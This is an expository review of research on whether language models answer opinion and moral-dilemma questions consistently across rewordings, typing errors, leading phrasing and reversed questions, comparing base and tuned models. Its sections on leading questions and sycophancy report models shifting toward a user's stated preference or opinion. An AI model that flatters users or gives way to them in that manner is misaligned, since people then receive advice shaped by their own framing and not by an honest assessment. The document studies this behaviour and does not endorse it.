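Base Llama 3's answers varied a good deal: it scored .12, whereas it would have scored 0 if it had given support of exactly .50 on every question. If answers are centred on an even split, an average distance of .12 means they lie about 17 percentage points from it, for instance .67 on half the questions and .33 on the other half. The model's score on euthanasia, about .20, corresponds to roughly .77 and .23. The simplest form of the indecision objection, that the model stays at the midpoint, is therefore wrong about base Llama 3.

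That movement need not reflect any view of the topic, however. A model that gave "yes" a probability of .67 on every question would score .12 on any topic where yes means support half the time. The models' lean towards yes, which the solved example may have strengthened in base models, has the same effect. It cannot be the whole explanation, because yes always means support in the questions on women's rights. A model with only that lean would have scored 0 there, but the base model scored about .1. Something else was also moving its answers, and because each prompt was run only once, a leftover preference for one letter could have been part of it.

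Indecision does more to explain why the base model's scores stayed within a narrow band. A model whose probabilities all lie between .33 and .67 can hardly score above .12 on any topic, even if its preferred answer changes with every question. Tuned Llama 3's worst score, .45, is almost at the ceiling, which a model can reach only by being nearly certain of support on some questions and nearly certain of opposition on others. If the base model resembled those in the census experiment, it was too undecided to score that badly, so part of the gap between the two models' worst scores must come from how strongly each commits to its answers.

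Both teams shuffled the options but used the shuffling differently. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders, which removed any preference for A from the result. Moore and colleagues asked each prompt once, with the options in a random order, so a preference for A would make the probability of "yes" vary from one prompt to the next and would count as inconsistency. Letter preference therefore can't explain the base models' low inconsistency scores. Those scores suggest that the effect was modest in the large models, which fits Moore and colleagues' observation that mainly the small models had an order bias.

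The objection implies that comparing models by this score across paraphrases is biased against tuned models, because a model that commits to an answer can change its answers more when a question is reworded. That bias might explain why tuned Llama 2 and tuned Yi did worse than their base models. Tuned Llama 3 did better than its base model despite the bias, so it is the study's most convincing evidence that tuning can make a model's answers steadier, contrary to the headline finding.

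Later work supports the view that tuned models answer consistently when a question's wording is fixed but vary when it changes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested four tuned models on five open survey questions, such as what the country's most important problem is, asking each question 200 times with random sampling. It compared one fixed prompt with a pool of ten paraphrases. With the fixed prompt, the answers from Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were as varied as if it had chosen among three or four equally likely options. With the paraphrases, that number rose to about nineteen. Changes to spacing and punctuation made almost no difference, so the added variation came from the question's phrasing or meaning.

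The pattern was much weaker in Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, whose answers already varied before the questions were paraphrased. When asked about the most important problem, it gave slightly less varied answers with the paraphrases. The measure ignores case, punctuation and articles but counts any other difference in wording as a different answer, so some of Qwen's increase may be new phrasing for the same opinion. The experiment included no base models, so it cannot show that tuning caused the pattern. It does show that a tuned model that answers consistently when asked repeatedly in one wording may answer far less consistently when the wording varies.

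### Good reasons for a bad topic score

Firmness also interacts with a known weakness of topic consistency, which is that it penalizes models for separating what is moral from what should be legal. A model could coherently hold that euthanasia can be morally right and that people have a right to decide how they die, but that a law allowing it would invite abuse. On the dataset's five euthanasia questions, it would support euthanasia on two (its morality and the right to decide) and oppose it on three (legalization, misuse and the risk of involuntary euthanasia). If it were certain of each answer, it would be penalized with a score of .44, which is higher than tuned Llama 3's actual score on this topic and close to the maximum.

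A model that expressed the same view with probabilities of .60 and .40 would score about .07, which is as good as base Llama 3's score on its best topic. The penalty for drawing a distinction therefore depends almost entirely on how extreme the model's probabilities are.

Tuned models may do worse on euthanasia partly because they pick up real differences between the questions and commit to different answers. The scores can't confirm this or rule it out. The high score could equally come from a tendency to answer yes with great confidence, so one would have to look at the five answers to tell. Paraphrases avoid this problem, at least in English, where the rewordings are reliable, because they all ask the same question.

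### When the letter and the written answer disagree

The scores also depend on the assumption that the probability of a letter represents the answer a model would give. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested this in *My Answer is C* (2024) on six tuned models, using 414 Pew survey questions, each asked with its options in ten orders. They recorded which letter was most probable as the model's first token, then let the model write its full reply and used a trained classifier to identify which option the reply chose.

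The option indicated by the first token's probabilities often didn't match the written reply. Among the tuned Llama 2 models, the mismatch was 66.2% at 7 billion parameters and 13.3% at 70 billion. Refusals were a major cause, and the 7-billion-parameter model refused about half the time. A reply can also open with a word such as "Sure", which makes the probabilities of the option letters at that point close to meaningless. But a considerable part of the mismatch remained after excluding refusals, in replies that chose a different option from the one the first token had indicated.

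Because Moore and colleagues knew of this result, they checked that their models put most of their probability on the letters. The check does not show that a model would have defended the same option in writing. The 13.3% mismatch for the large Llama 2, which both teams studied, is modest and is a reasonable guide to the size of the problem to expect.

For the comparison with base models, it matters whether written answers are steadier than letters. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of each model's choices over ten orderings of the options, with lower entropy meaning more consistency. With a loose instruction, the large Llama 2 scored .62 by its letters and .43 by its written replies. When told to start its answer with a single letter, it scored .54 and .52, so its written replies were only slightly steadier. The smallest Llama 2 was much steadier in its written replies under every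 instruction, while Mistral's Mixtral was steadier by its letters.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, found the same thing with knowledge questions that contained typing errors, swapped words or reordered options. In models whose written answers often disagreed with their letter answers, the written answers were more consistent. The two disagreed 56.8% of the time in Google's Gemma 7B, where reordering the options produced an entropy of .87 for letters and .56 for text. They disagreed 10.2% of the time in Mistral 7B, where both entropies were .52. The large tuned models in the Stanford study should be closer to Mistral 7B.

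A model that declines every time is perfectly consistent, so part of the consistency of small Llama 2's written replies in the survey may be repeated refusal, which tells us little about whether it would defend the same position twice. The Stanford team's own comparison also went mostly the other way, with written answers less consistent than lettered ones, though Llama 2 was again the exception. *My Answer is C* required the models to choose an option, while the Stanford study had them write arguments, which could favour both sides.

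*My Answer is C* also reports that the large Llama 2 rated C most probable about 85% of the time when the prompt included a sample question with "C" as its answer, compared with 32% when the prompt had no sample and asked for a reply starting with a letter. Moore and colleagues gave their base models a solved example too, and the letter beside its selected answer varied. If base models copy letters as readily as this tuned model did, the changing letter would have shifted their answers and raised their inconsistency scores. That would also have worked against the base models, so it doesn't explain their lower scores.

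### The comparison that would settle it

The materials for a better test already exist. Moore and colleagues released their questions and code, and anyone can download the three pairs of models.

The test should use the English paraphrases and leave out topic consistency, because two questions on the same topic can differ in ways that justify different answers. It would give the model each wording with the two options in both orders and average the answers, so that a preference for one letter cancels out. Either both base and fine-tuned models would get the sample question or neither would, and if both did, its answer would be "no" as often as "yes". For each question, the test would then report how undecided the model was within each wording and how much its answer changed between wordings, as in the calculation for the hesitant and firm models.

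Comparing the two models when they are equally committed would settle whether the base model is steady or merely undecided. One way is to keep only the questions on which both models give their preferred answer a probability of at least .80 in most wordings, then count how often that preference flips, ignoring flips that barely cross the midpoint. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) uses a broadly similar control. It compares base and tuned models example by example, and it compares the variety of their written explanations only on examples where both chose the same answer. Another option is to flatten the tuned model's probabilities until it is as undecided, on average, as its base model, and then recompute the Stanford score.

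If tuned models still changed their answers more than base models after such matching, tuning would have made them less steady in the ordinary sense, and the Stanford headline finding would stand. If the gap closed, the finding would reflect a difference in how strongly the models commit to an answer, which tuning is known to increase by narrowing what a model will say. Given the census results, it is also quite likely that base models are so seldom confident that few questions would qualify for the comparison. On the questions that didn't qualify, the base model would have no settled answer for tuning to disrupt.

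## Survey wording and typing errors before and after human-feedback training

Moore and colleagues reworded their questions without trying to push the answer either way. People type questions less carefully. Some of their questions lead towards an answer, some leave out an option, and many contain typing errors. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested changes like these in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023). They compared Llama 2 base models at three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) with the chat versions that Meta had trained with RLHF, and also tested three other tuned models.

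They were mainly interested in whether language models could stand in for people in opinion surveys. A common objection was that models' answers depend too much on wording. But people's answers also depend on wording, in regular ways that survey researchers call response biases. The team wanted to know whether models show the same biases.

### Eight ways to alter a question

The team changed the survey questions in five ways known to sway people and three that people mostly ignore. The table gives an example of each. The example about news comes from the study's questions, and the others are invented.

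| Change | Before | After | Usual effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading question | Are you more a sharer or a receiver of news? | Wouldn't you say you are more a sharer of news? | More choose the suggested answer |
| "Forbid" for "not allow" | Should the law allow euthanasia or not allow it? | Should the law allow euthanasia or forbid it? | Fewer choose the ban |
| Order of options | "Very important" comes first | "Very important" comes last | Early options gain in print, late ones when read aloud |
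| "Don't know" option | The list includes "don't know" | The list leaves it out | More choose the middle |
| Middle option | The scale has no middle | The scale has a neutral middle | Many move to the middle |
| Wrong key | Should euthanasia be legal? | Should euthanasia be legsl? | Little or none |
| Swapped letters | Should euthanasia be legal? | Should euthansaia be lgeal? | Little or none |
| Scrambled letters | Should euthanasia be legal? | Suohld etahnuisaa be lgael? | Little or none |

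The full set has 2,578 pairs of questions built from Pew surveys, each with an original and an altered version. The team drew 50 answers to every question from each model and counted how often the model chose the option that the change would make people favour. If a model chose that option in 30 of its 50 answers to the original and 36 of 50 to the altered version, it shifted by 12 percentage points. The team then averaged the shifts for each kind of pair.

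They averaged the shifts across questions because 50 answers give only a rough estimate. A model that is evenly divided can easily differ by ten points between two batches of 50 answers to the same question. But shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average. A model that moved 20 points towards the suggested answer on half the questions and 20 points away from it on the rest would average zero. A small average shift therefore shows only that the change did not push the model's answers in a common direction, not that its answers to each question were steady. The Stanford inconsistency score avoids this problem because it counts every shift as a distance, whatever its direction.

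### Less movement from wording, more from typing errors

The five changes that sway people shifted the answers of the RLHF versions of Llama 2 less than those of their base models. The base models also imitated people poorly, because their answers often shifted in directions that people's answers do not.

The result was reversed for typing errors. Tjuatja and colleagues found larger effects in the RLHF versions in 23 of 29 settings, and the effects were 81% larger on average. If RLHF made no difference, 23 or more of the 29 settings would go this way only about once in 860 tries. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because all the settings use the same three pairs of models. The 81% is a relative figure, so it could describe a rise from one point to 1.8 points or from ten points to 18.

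So RLHF would seem to make answers steadier in a study that tested only leading questions and similar wording changes, but less steady in one that tested only misspelt questions. Both findings would be correct for what was measured, so a claim that tuned models are "more consistent" or "less consistent" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of change made to the question. Moore and colleagues' neutral paraphrases are another kind of change, and neither finding predicts how tuned models will do on them.

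The results for both wording and typing errors are harder to interpret because models differ in how strongly they favor one answer. Suppose a leading phrase triples the odds of "yes" in two models. If the first starts at an even split, its probability of "yes" rises from .50 to .75. If the second starts at .95, its probability rises only to about .98. Because tuned models favor one answer more strongly, some of their apparent resistance to leading wording could come from this smaller change in probability. A change strong enough to reverse an answer has the opposite effect and makes the model with the stronger preference look less consistent, as with the Stanford score. The typing errors may have reversed some of the tuned models' answers in this way, though nobody has checked.

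Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models prefer particular answer letters, which could also explain why the base models' answers shifted more when the options were reordered.

### Doubts about the leading questions

The study's 176 leading questions are the part of the experiment closest to everyday use, and also the most disputed. Each turns a two-way choice into a yes-or-no question with a phrase such as "wouldn't you agree". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objects that such negative questions are ambiguous because it is not always clear whether a "yes" agrees or disagrees.

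In his own experiment, Braun asked five newer tuned models questions about legal texts and compared "do you agree" with "don't you agree". In English, every model said "yes" more often to the negative form, by roughly four to eight percentage points. All five still said "no" more often than their answers to a neutral two-way choice would imply. Some of the apparent response to leading questions may therefore be a response to the negation itself.

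The objection is less serious for the comparison between base and tuned models, because both got the same questions. It would matter if tuning changed how a model interprets "wouldn't you agree." That is possible, but Braun tested no base models, so his results can't show whether it happens.

The result may not carry over to controversial topics, because Tjuatja and colleagues did not sort their questions by controversy. They averaged questions about habits, such as whether someone shares news or only reads it, together with questions about public policy. Moore and colleagues later found that models are much more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. It is quite possible that RLHF makes answers to leading questions about habits more consistent but does nothing for leading questions about abortion, and the averages would not show this difference.

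The design also does not isolate the effect of human feedback. Meta's chat models went through supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, so the gap between a base model and its chat version reflects both. Results from the other tuned models in the study left the effect of instruction tuning alone unclear. "RLHF models" is a fair name for the chat models, but it does not establish that RLHF caused the difference.

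### Typing errors in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on base and tuned pairs from 2025 or 2026. Several teams have repeated parts of it.

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) is the closest study in design. The team took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs and values, altered each in ten ways and asked every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews with nine models. Typing errors still changed answers. Replacing a letter with a wrong one disrupted answers more than swapping two letters, perhaps because swaps are common in the text that models learn from. For most models, paraphrasing a whole question changed answers more than replacing single words with synonyms. But all nine models were tuned, and the team says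 the study leaves open how base models would behave.

Rupprecht and colleagues also use a measure that would be hard to apply to base models. They call a response fully robust only if the 25 answers to the altered question have exactly the same distribution as the 25 answers to the original. A model evenly divided between two options and unaffected by the change would meet this standard only about 11% of the time, because its counts vary by chance, while a model that always gives the same answer would meet it every time. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters often passed on more than half the questions and the smallest Llama on fewer than 5%, and some of that difference must come from the randomness already present in the small model's answers. A base model would very probably fail for the same reason.

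The best recent evidence comparing how typing errors affect base models and their tuned versions comes from questions with right answers. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families and their tuned versions. They wrote a program that imitates real keyboard slips, such as hitting the neighbouring key, and used it to misspell reading, reasoning and translation tasks in up to twelve languages. Tuned models did better than base models on clean text, but the team concludes that tuning may also make them more brittle when the text contains errors.

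That agrees with the part of the 2023 result about typing errors, in three newer model families. However, the agreement is looser than it looks. A model that scores higher on clean text has more points to lose, so a bigger drop can simply reflect a higher starting score. Getting a sum wrong is also a different kind of failure from changing an answer on euthanasia. A typing error in a sum can hide a number the model needs, while the topic of a misspelt question about euthanasia is usually still clear.

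More capable models still have this problem. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors and changes to spacing lowered models' accuracy by several points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as models with downloadable weights. Paraphrases did less harm and sometimes helped. On the opinion questions used by Rupprecht and colleagues, however, paraphrasing was among the more disruptive changes. One plausible reason is that having a right answer keeps a model's responses stable across phrasings, and opinion questions have no right answer. If so, robustness tests on factual tasks will overstate how consistently models respond to reworded questions on contested topics.

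### Leading questions in newer models

The other half of the 2023 result, that RLHF models are less swayed by leading wording, has not held up as well. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, compared neutral questions, such as "Is Luna the better choice?" for a cat's name, with leading versions, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?". He used 20 everyday decisions, from cat names to job offers, and asked about both options in each so that a model's preference for one option and any fixed tendency to say yes would cancel out.

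Four of the model families he tested have a public base model as well as tuned versions, and tuning did not make the leading question less effective in any of them. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, adding "right?" raised agreement by 9 points in the base model and by 16 after preference optimization. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the effect went from −1 point in the base model to +9 after the final stage of training.

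Tuning also appears to make models more sensitive to how sure the user sounds. When Parikh replaced "right?" with the more tentative "maybe?", the base models agreed about as often as before, but the tuned models agreed 10 to 28 points more often.

These examples involve cat names and job offers, so they aren't direct evidence about contested politics. But they contradict the idea that tuning generally protects a model against leading questions.

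In Parikh's larger survey of 106 models, most of them tuned, the "right?" wording lowered agreement by 7 points on average, and in most families the newer models agreed less under it than the older ones did. But that average depends on the neutral question used for comparison. The drop was 1.4 points when the neutral version listed both options and 17 points when it asked "Should I go with Luna?", even though the decisions and nearly all the models were the same. The measured effect of a leading question therefore depends partly on the choice of neutral question. This also applies to Tjuatja and colleagues, who compared a yes-or-no question with a choice between two options.

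When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. A drop in agreement under the "right?" wording therefore doesn't mean that a model is unaffected by the user's stated preference.

A test with moral questions also shows no single effect of tuning. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave models a short description of someone's action and inserted a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as if the model had already given it. The user then expressed the opposite opinion. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict than it did after a neutral remark. They scored individual questions in log-odds, which avoids the compression of probabilities near 0 and 1 that makes committed models look unmoved.

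In most of the 30 model lineages studied, the base model already gave way to the user. The probability of abandoning the verdict under pressure typically changed by about 11 percentage points from base to finished model, rising in some lineages and falling in others. The developers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 tuned two models from the same base, one for ordinary instructions and one for step-by-step reasoning. The instruction model gave way less than the base, while the reasoning model gave way more. The three RLHF models in the 2023 study all came from one developer and one generation of training, so their smaller response to leading wording may result from how Meta tuned Llama 2.

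## Moral dilemmas asked in reversed form

A reversed question puts the same choice the other way round, so a consistent respondent swaps "yes" for "no". It doesn't favour either answer, whereas a leading question does, and a changed answer to a leading question may only reflect the question's wording. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put reversed questions to people, to four tuned models and, in their last study, to a base model. They concluded that training models as chatbots is the likely source of the inconsistencies they found.

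404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question is "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and the other is "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" A model that answers "no" to both tells one user to stay on the call and another user in the same position to go and help.

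A model could answer "no" to the "leave" version because of yes-no bias, which is a lean towards one of the two answers whatever the question, or omission bias, which is a preference for leaving things as they are over taking action. Asking the "stay" version separates the two, because omission bias would favour "yes" there, while a lean towards "no" would still favour "no". If a model chooses to help in 40% of its answers to the "leave" version and 70% of its answers to the "stay" version, the 30-point difference is its yes-no bias. The average, 55%, is how often it helps once that bias cancels out.

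### From historical dilemmas to Reddit

The paper, which first circulated as *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), reports four studies. In Study 1, 285 people from a representative US sample and four tuned models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, which set a person's own interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. On these, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. The other 13 set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. On these, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people, whether or not acting would break a rule.

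The team preregistered Study 2, recruited 474 people and rewrote the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The omission bias appeared again. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice changed with the wording, but people did not have this tendency. In a 2024 abstract, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as the exception among the models.

Study 3, also preregistered, tested 491 people and the four models on everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Answers to the two versions differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and by 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models, according to 404 Media. Even the most consistent model was about twice as sensitive to the reversal as people were.

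The omission bias was larger still. On questions about helping others, people chose to help about half the time, whether or not helping required action. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

That is a weaker test of consistency, however, because it changes the situation. In 404 Media's version of the roommate example, the meeting has not started and you are already sitting next to your roommate. A sensible adviser could treat that differently from walking out of a call. The models' 50-point change is still notable because people's answers barely changed, but only the yes-no comparison keeps the situation the same.

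The lean towards "no" is the opposite of the lean towards "yes" that Moore and colleagues found on political topics, so chatbots evidently don't have one habitual answer to every question. The difference may arise because "no" is usually the cautious reply when someone asks a chatbot whether to do something drastic, but not when someone asks whether it supports equal pay.

### How clean the comparison with a base model is

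To find the source of the biases, Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained base model, the chat version and a model called Centaur (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Centaur is a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The chat version had strong omission and yes-no biases, but the base model and Centaur did not.

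This is the right kind of comparison, and including Centaur strengthens it. With only the base and chat versions, any further training might have seemed enough to produce the biases. Centaur also had further training but did not acquire them, which suggests that they come from something specific to training a chatbot. Centaur's result is less surprising, though, given that its developers trained it to predict people's choices and people showed little yes-no bias.

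All three models belong to one family, so the result may not apply to others. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base models behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so extending the explanation to those models is an inference. As with Llama 2, the gap between the base and chat versions also reflects all of Meta's tuning, not just the part that used people's ratings. The claim in the paper's abstract, that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbots, is suitably cautious. In Dolan's article, co-author Maximilian Maier goes further, saying that aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour "induced" the biases. He also argues that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such problems. Study 4 supports the claim about chat training as a whole much better than any claim about ratings.

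The base model may also have been undecided, as many large base models were when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave them census questions. A model that picks "yes" and "no" equally often will choose to help in half its answers to either version, so its yes-no bias is zero. If base Llama 3.1 did this, it had no steady moral view for the chat version to lose, and a lean towards "no" became visible only when the chat version began to commit to answers.

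### Three reasons to answer "no"

Other researchers had already doubted that short answers to moral dilemmas reveal much about a model's morality. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that merely relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' judgments, and concluded that earlier claims about those judgments could not be maintained.

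Huang (2026), at Princeton University, made a more specific objection to the reversed-question test in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. When a prompt ends with "Answer only with yes or no", a "no" is at once a rejection of what the question proposes, a particular word, and the last option listed. A model biased toward any of these will answer "no" to both versions of a dilemma, and the test can't show which bias was responsible.

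Huang took 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues, rewrote one, and put them to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Counting different reasoning settings separately, he tested 23 configurations in 1.35 million trials. He reversed each question by changing one word, "approve" to "oppose", and also reversed the order of the options. The table shows how four imaginary models would answer the resulting versions.

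| Question and options | Approves of the action | Prefers the word "no" | Rejects any proposal | Prefers the last option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? Yes or no | Yes | No | No | No |
| Do you approve? No or yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Do you oppose? Yes or no | No | No | No | No |
| Do you oppose? No or yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Changing the order of the options identifies the model that prefers the last one. The two models in the middle columns still look identical, so Huang replaced the words "yes" and "no" with letters. Half of these prompts use "A" for yes and "B" for no, and half do the opposite. With both verbs and both orders, this gives eight versions of each dilemma. A model that rejects any proposal will keep choosing whichever letter means no, while a model that only favors the word "no" will no longer have that word as an option. The same prompts also show whether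 a model prefers one letter.

Scores run from −1, for a model that always answers "no", to 1, for one that always answers "yes". A consistent model scores 0 because its answer flips when "approve" is changed to "oppose". With reasoning off and the options in their usual order, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −.74, meaning that the share of its answers favouring an action differed by 74 percentage points between the two versions. About −.40 of that score came from the answer "no" itself and the rest from "no" being listed last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −.91, of which −.70 came from "no" itself.

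When letters replaced the words, the tendency to reject proposals almost disappeared, and both models scored about .04. Their bias therefore seems to have come mostly from favoring a word and a position, rather than from moral caution. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet 4.5 because only 11 dilemmas produced enough usable answers, and on those it strongly preferred one of the letters.

Some newer models had the opposite problem. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off looked nearly consistent on the ordinary yes-or-no test, scoring −.08. When it had to answer with letters, it scored .42 toward agreeing with whatever the question proposed, which means it chose the letter for "yes" about 71% of the time. A consistent model would average 50%.

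### Ratings and written answers

Huang also measured what the models favoured without asking yes-or-no questions, by having them rate how acceptable each course of action was. He varied the scale, the wording and the direction of the numbers, and asked about the action in some prompts and its alternative in others. He combined the ratings from 24 such forms into a single rating from −1 to 1 for each dilemma.

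These ratings were much steadier than the yes-or-no answers. For a typical dilemma, they varied by about .10 to .21 between forms, depending on the configuration, while the yes-no bias reached .9. A model's yes-or-no answers to "approve" and "oppose" mostly agreed when its rating clearly favoured one side, but the bias could make them differ widely when the rating was close to zero.

Huang described this pattern with a formula for the probability that a model chooses a given course of action:

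P(choose) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m) / s))

Here θ is the model's rating of the action and m is its pull towards an answer, which has opposite signs for "approve" and "oppose". The probability changes more gradually with the rating when s is larger, so a small s means a decisive model. For the effect of the word "no" on Haiku 4.5, m is about −.42 and s about .375. On a dilemma that Haiku rates at exactly zero, the formula gives a 25% chance of choosing the action when the question uses "approve" and a 75% chance when it uses "oppose". On the dilemma with Haiku's highest rating, .72, the chances are 69% and 95%.

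Huang fitted the formula to the original 20 dilemmas and used it to predict Haiku's answers to ten new ones. The predicted average pull towards the word "no" (−.44) was close to the observed average (−.49), but the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor (a correlation of .20).

The same formula helps quantify the doubt about Study 4. Suppose a base model had the same pull towards "no" as Haiku but an s four times as large, because its probabilities hardly respond to anything. On an evenly balanced dilemma, it would choose the action 43% of the time under "approve" and 57% under "oppose", a gap of 14 points instead of Haiku's 50. Comparing only the gaps could therefore suggest a bias in a chat model and almost none in its base model, even if training had not changed the pull. Estimating m separately for the two Llama models would show whether this happened.

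Being undecided about a dilemma is not enough to create a bias. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 mini was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, but it had almost no bias towards the word "no". The main analysis excludes two dilemmas about a vet because several models refused them. GPT-5.4 mini was inconsistent when answering with letters, because it agreed too readily in that format.

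Huang also removed the answer options and asked the models to say in their own words what they would do. Two judge models, a Claude Opus and a GPT model, then labelled the replies. The judges agreed that 97.5% of the 23,035 replies took a side, and they never assigned opposite sides to the same reply. The written decisions also matched the ratings closely, with a typical correlation of .87. Contradictory yes-or-no answers can therefore hide a fairly steady preference for one side.

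Letting models reason first often helped. It brought the score closer to zero by .31 for Haiku 4.5 and by .70 for Sonnet 4.5. But in GPT-5.4 mini, the bias on the ordinary test was larger with low reasoning (.19) than with none (.01). Turning reasoning on also doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. Sonnet 4.6 on its low setting produced no reasoning in 96.5% of its replies.

### What survives of the original claim

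Huang confirmed that reversing a moral question can change a model's answer, using models released after those that Cheung and colleagues tested. His main experiment may understate the effect because he changed only one word in each question, while Cheung and colleagues rewrote the whole question, so that one version might ask whether to "leave" and the other whether to "stay". When he repeated the experiment with rewritten questions on three models, Haiku's score went from −.74 to −.94 and Sonnet 4.5's from −.91 to −.96.

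The rewritten questions also weakened one of Huang's results. Luna's tendency to agree with any proposal fell from about .4 to between .07 and .13, too small to distinguish from zero. A bias towards "no" of −.29 appeared where there had been almost none. The size of a model's bias, and sometimes the kind, depends on how the researcher reverses the question.

The bias towards "no" is strong in some models, absent in others and reversed in a few, so it is not general to chatbots. Where it is strongest, it seems to have little to do with morality.

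Huang designed his experiment around yes and no rather than omission bias, but his ratings allow a rough check for omission bias too. Five dilemmas in the main analysis come in two forms, one where the choice with the better consequences requires action and one where it only requires leaving things alone. For the dilemmas about assisted suicide and an endowment, all 23 configurations rated that choice higher when it required no action, by about .2 and .6 on average, respectively. For the other three dilemmas, the ratings went up in some configurations and down in others. Omission bias thus seems to persist without a yes-or-no answer on some dilemmas, including one close to euthanasia, but not on all.

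Huang tested no base models, so his study can't confirm or refute the claim that tuning causes the biases. His ten main models are all finished commercial products, and the two downloadable models he also tested, from Alibaba and Nvidia, are tuned as well. The claim still rests on Study 4, which tested only one model family and used a base model whose answers may have been too undecided to show a bias.

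### "Should" and "should not"

A question can also be reversed by adding "not". Elkins and Chun (2026) tested this on 16 models and 14 dilemmas in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. In one dilemma, a hospital must decide whether to override a patient's refusal of treatment. The models had to agree or disagree with "They should" in one version and "They should not" in another. Two further versions added a goal and a condition, such as "even if it means", so they changed more than whether the statement was negated. Each model answered every version 30 times, for a total of about 27,000 answers.

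Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with a "should not" statement as support for the action. By that measure, four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters supported the proposed actions 24% of the time when the statement said "should" and 77% when it said "should not". That means the models agreed with 24% of the "should" statements and 23% of the "should not" statements. On average, adding "not" barely changed their answers, and they disagreed with about three-quarters of the statements of each kind. This resembles the lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, though these models may have barely processed the negation.

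Someone who thinks the hospital may override the refusal but has no duty to do so could consistently disagree with both "should" and "should not". To check for this, Elkins and Chun had people read and classify a sample of the replies. Only 1 of 198 called the action permissible in this sense, so this explains very little of the instability. In 13% of the replies, the reasoning contradicted the model's stated decision. The readers also found that the agree-or-disagree measure overstated actual support for the actions by 38%, partly because it hid abstentions, so the instability is real but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

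The larger commercial models were mostly steadier, but agreement among the models fell from 73% with "should" to 59% with "should not". Removing random sampling did not help, which suggests the changes were not just due to chance. Grok 4.1's reasoning version was 57% less sensitive to the framing than its non-reasoning version. Elkins and Chun list no base model, so their study shows how tuned models handle negation but not whether tuning made them better or worse at it.

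### The same quarrel from another point of view

Users usually tell a story rather than reverse a question or add a "not", and two people may tell the same story differently. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each of 2,939 posts from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum in 11 ways. Some rewrites made trivial edits, such as changing the weather. Others told the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. The rest added a sentence that might sway the reader, such as a remark that everyone had sided with the narrator. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict.

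GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts, choosing from five options that included the narrator being at fault, the other person being at fault, and nobody being at fault. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is hardly more than chance, because the models gave a different verdict 4% to 13% of the time when they judged an unchanged post again. Changing the point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after trivial edits but changed when the point of view did.

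Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable. A narrator describing a quarrel has an interest in how it sounds, so a careful reader might trust the account less than an outsider's. The effects of the added sentences fit this reading. For instance, the models often blamed the narrator more when the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong. A change also need not be a complete reversal, because there are five possible verdicts. Moving from "nobody is at fault" to "the other person is at fault" counts as a change, although the narrator is blameless in both.

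Verdicts changed mostly in morally ambiguous cases. The less consistently a model judged an unchanged post, the more likely its verdict was to change after a rewrite, with correlations between .37 and .71 depending on the model. Verdicts changed most often on posts in which nobody was to blame. This fits Huang's finding that the wording of a question matters most when a model's ratings of the two sides are nearly equal. It also means that almost any model would look consistent if it were tested only on clear-cut dilemmas.

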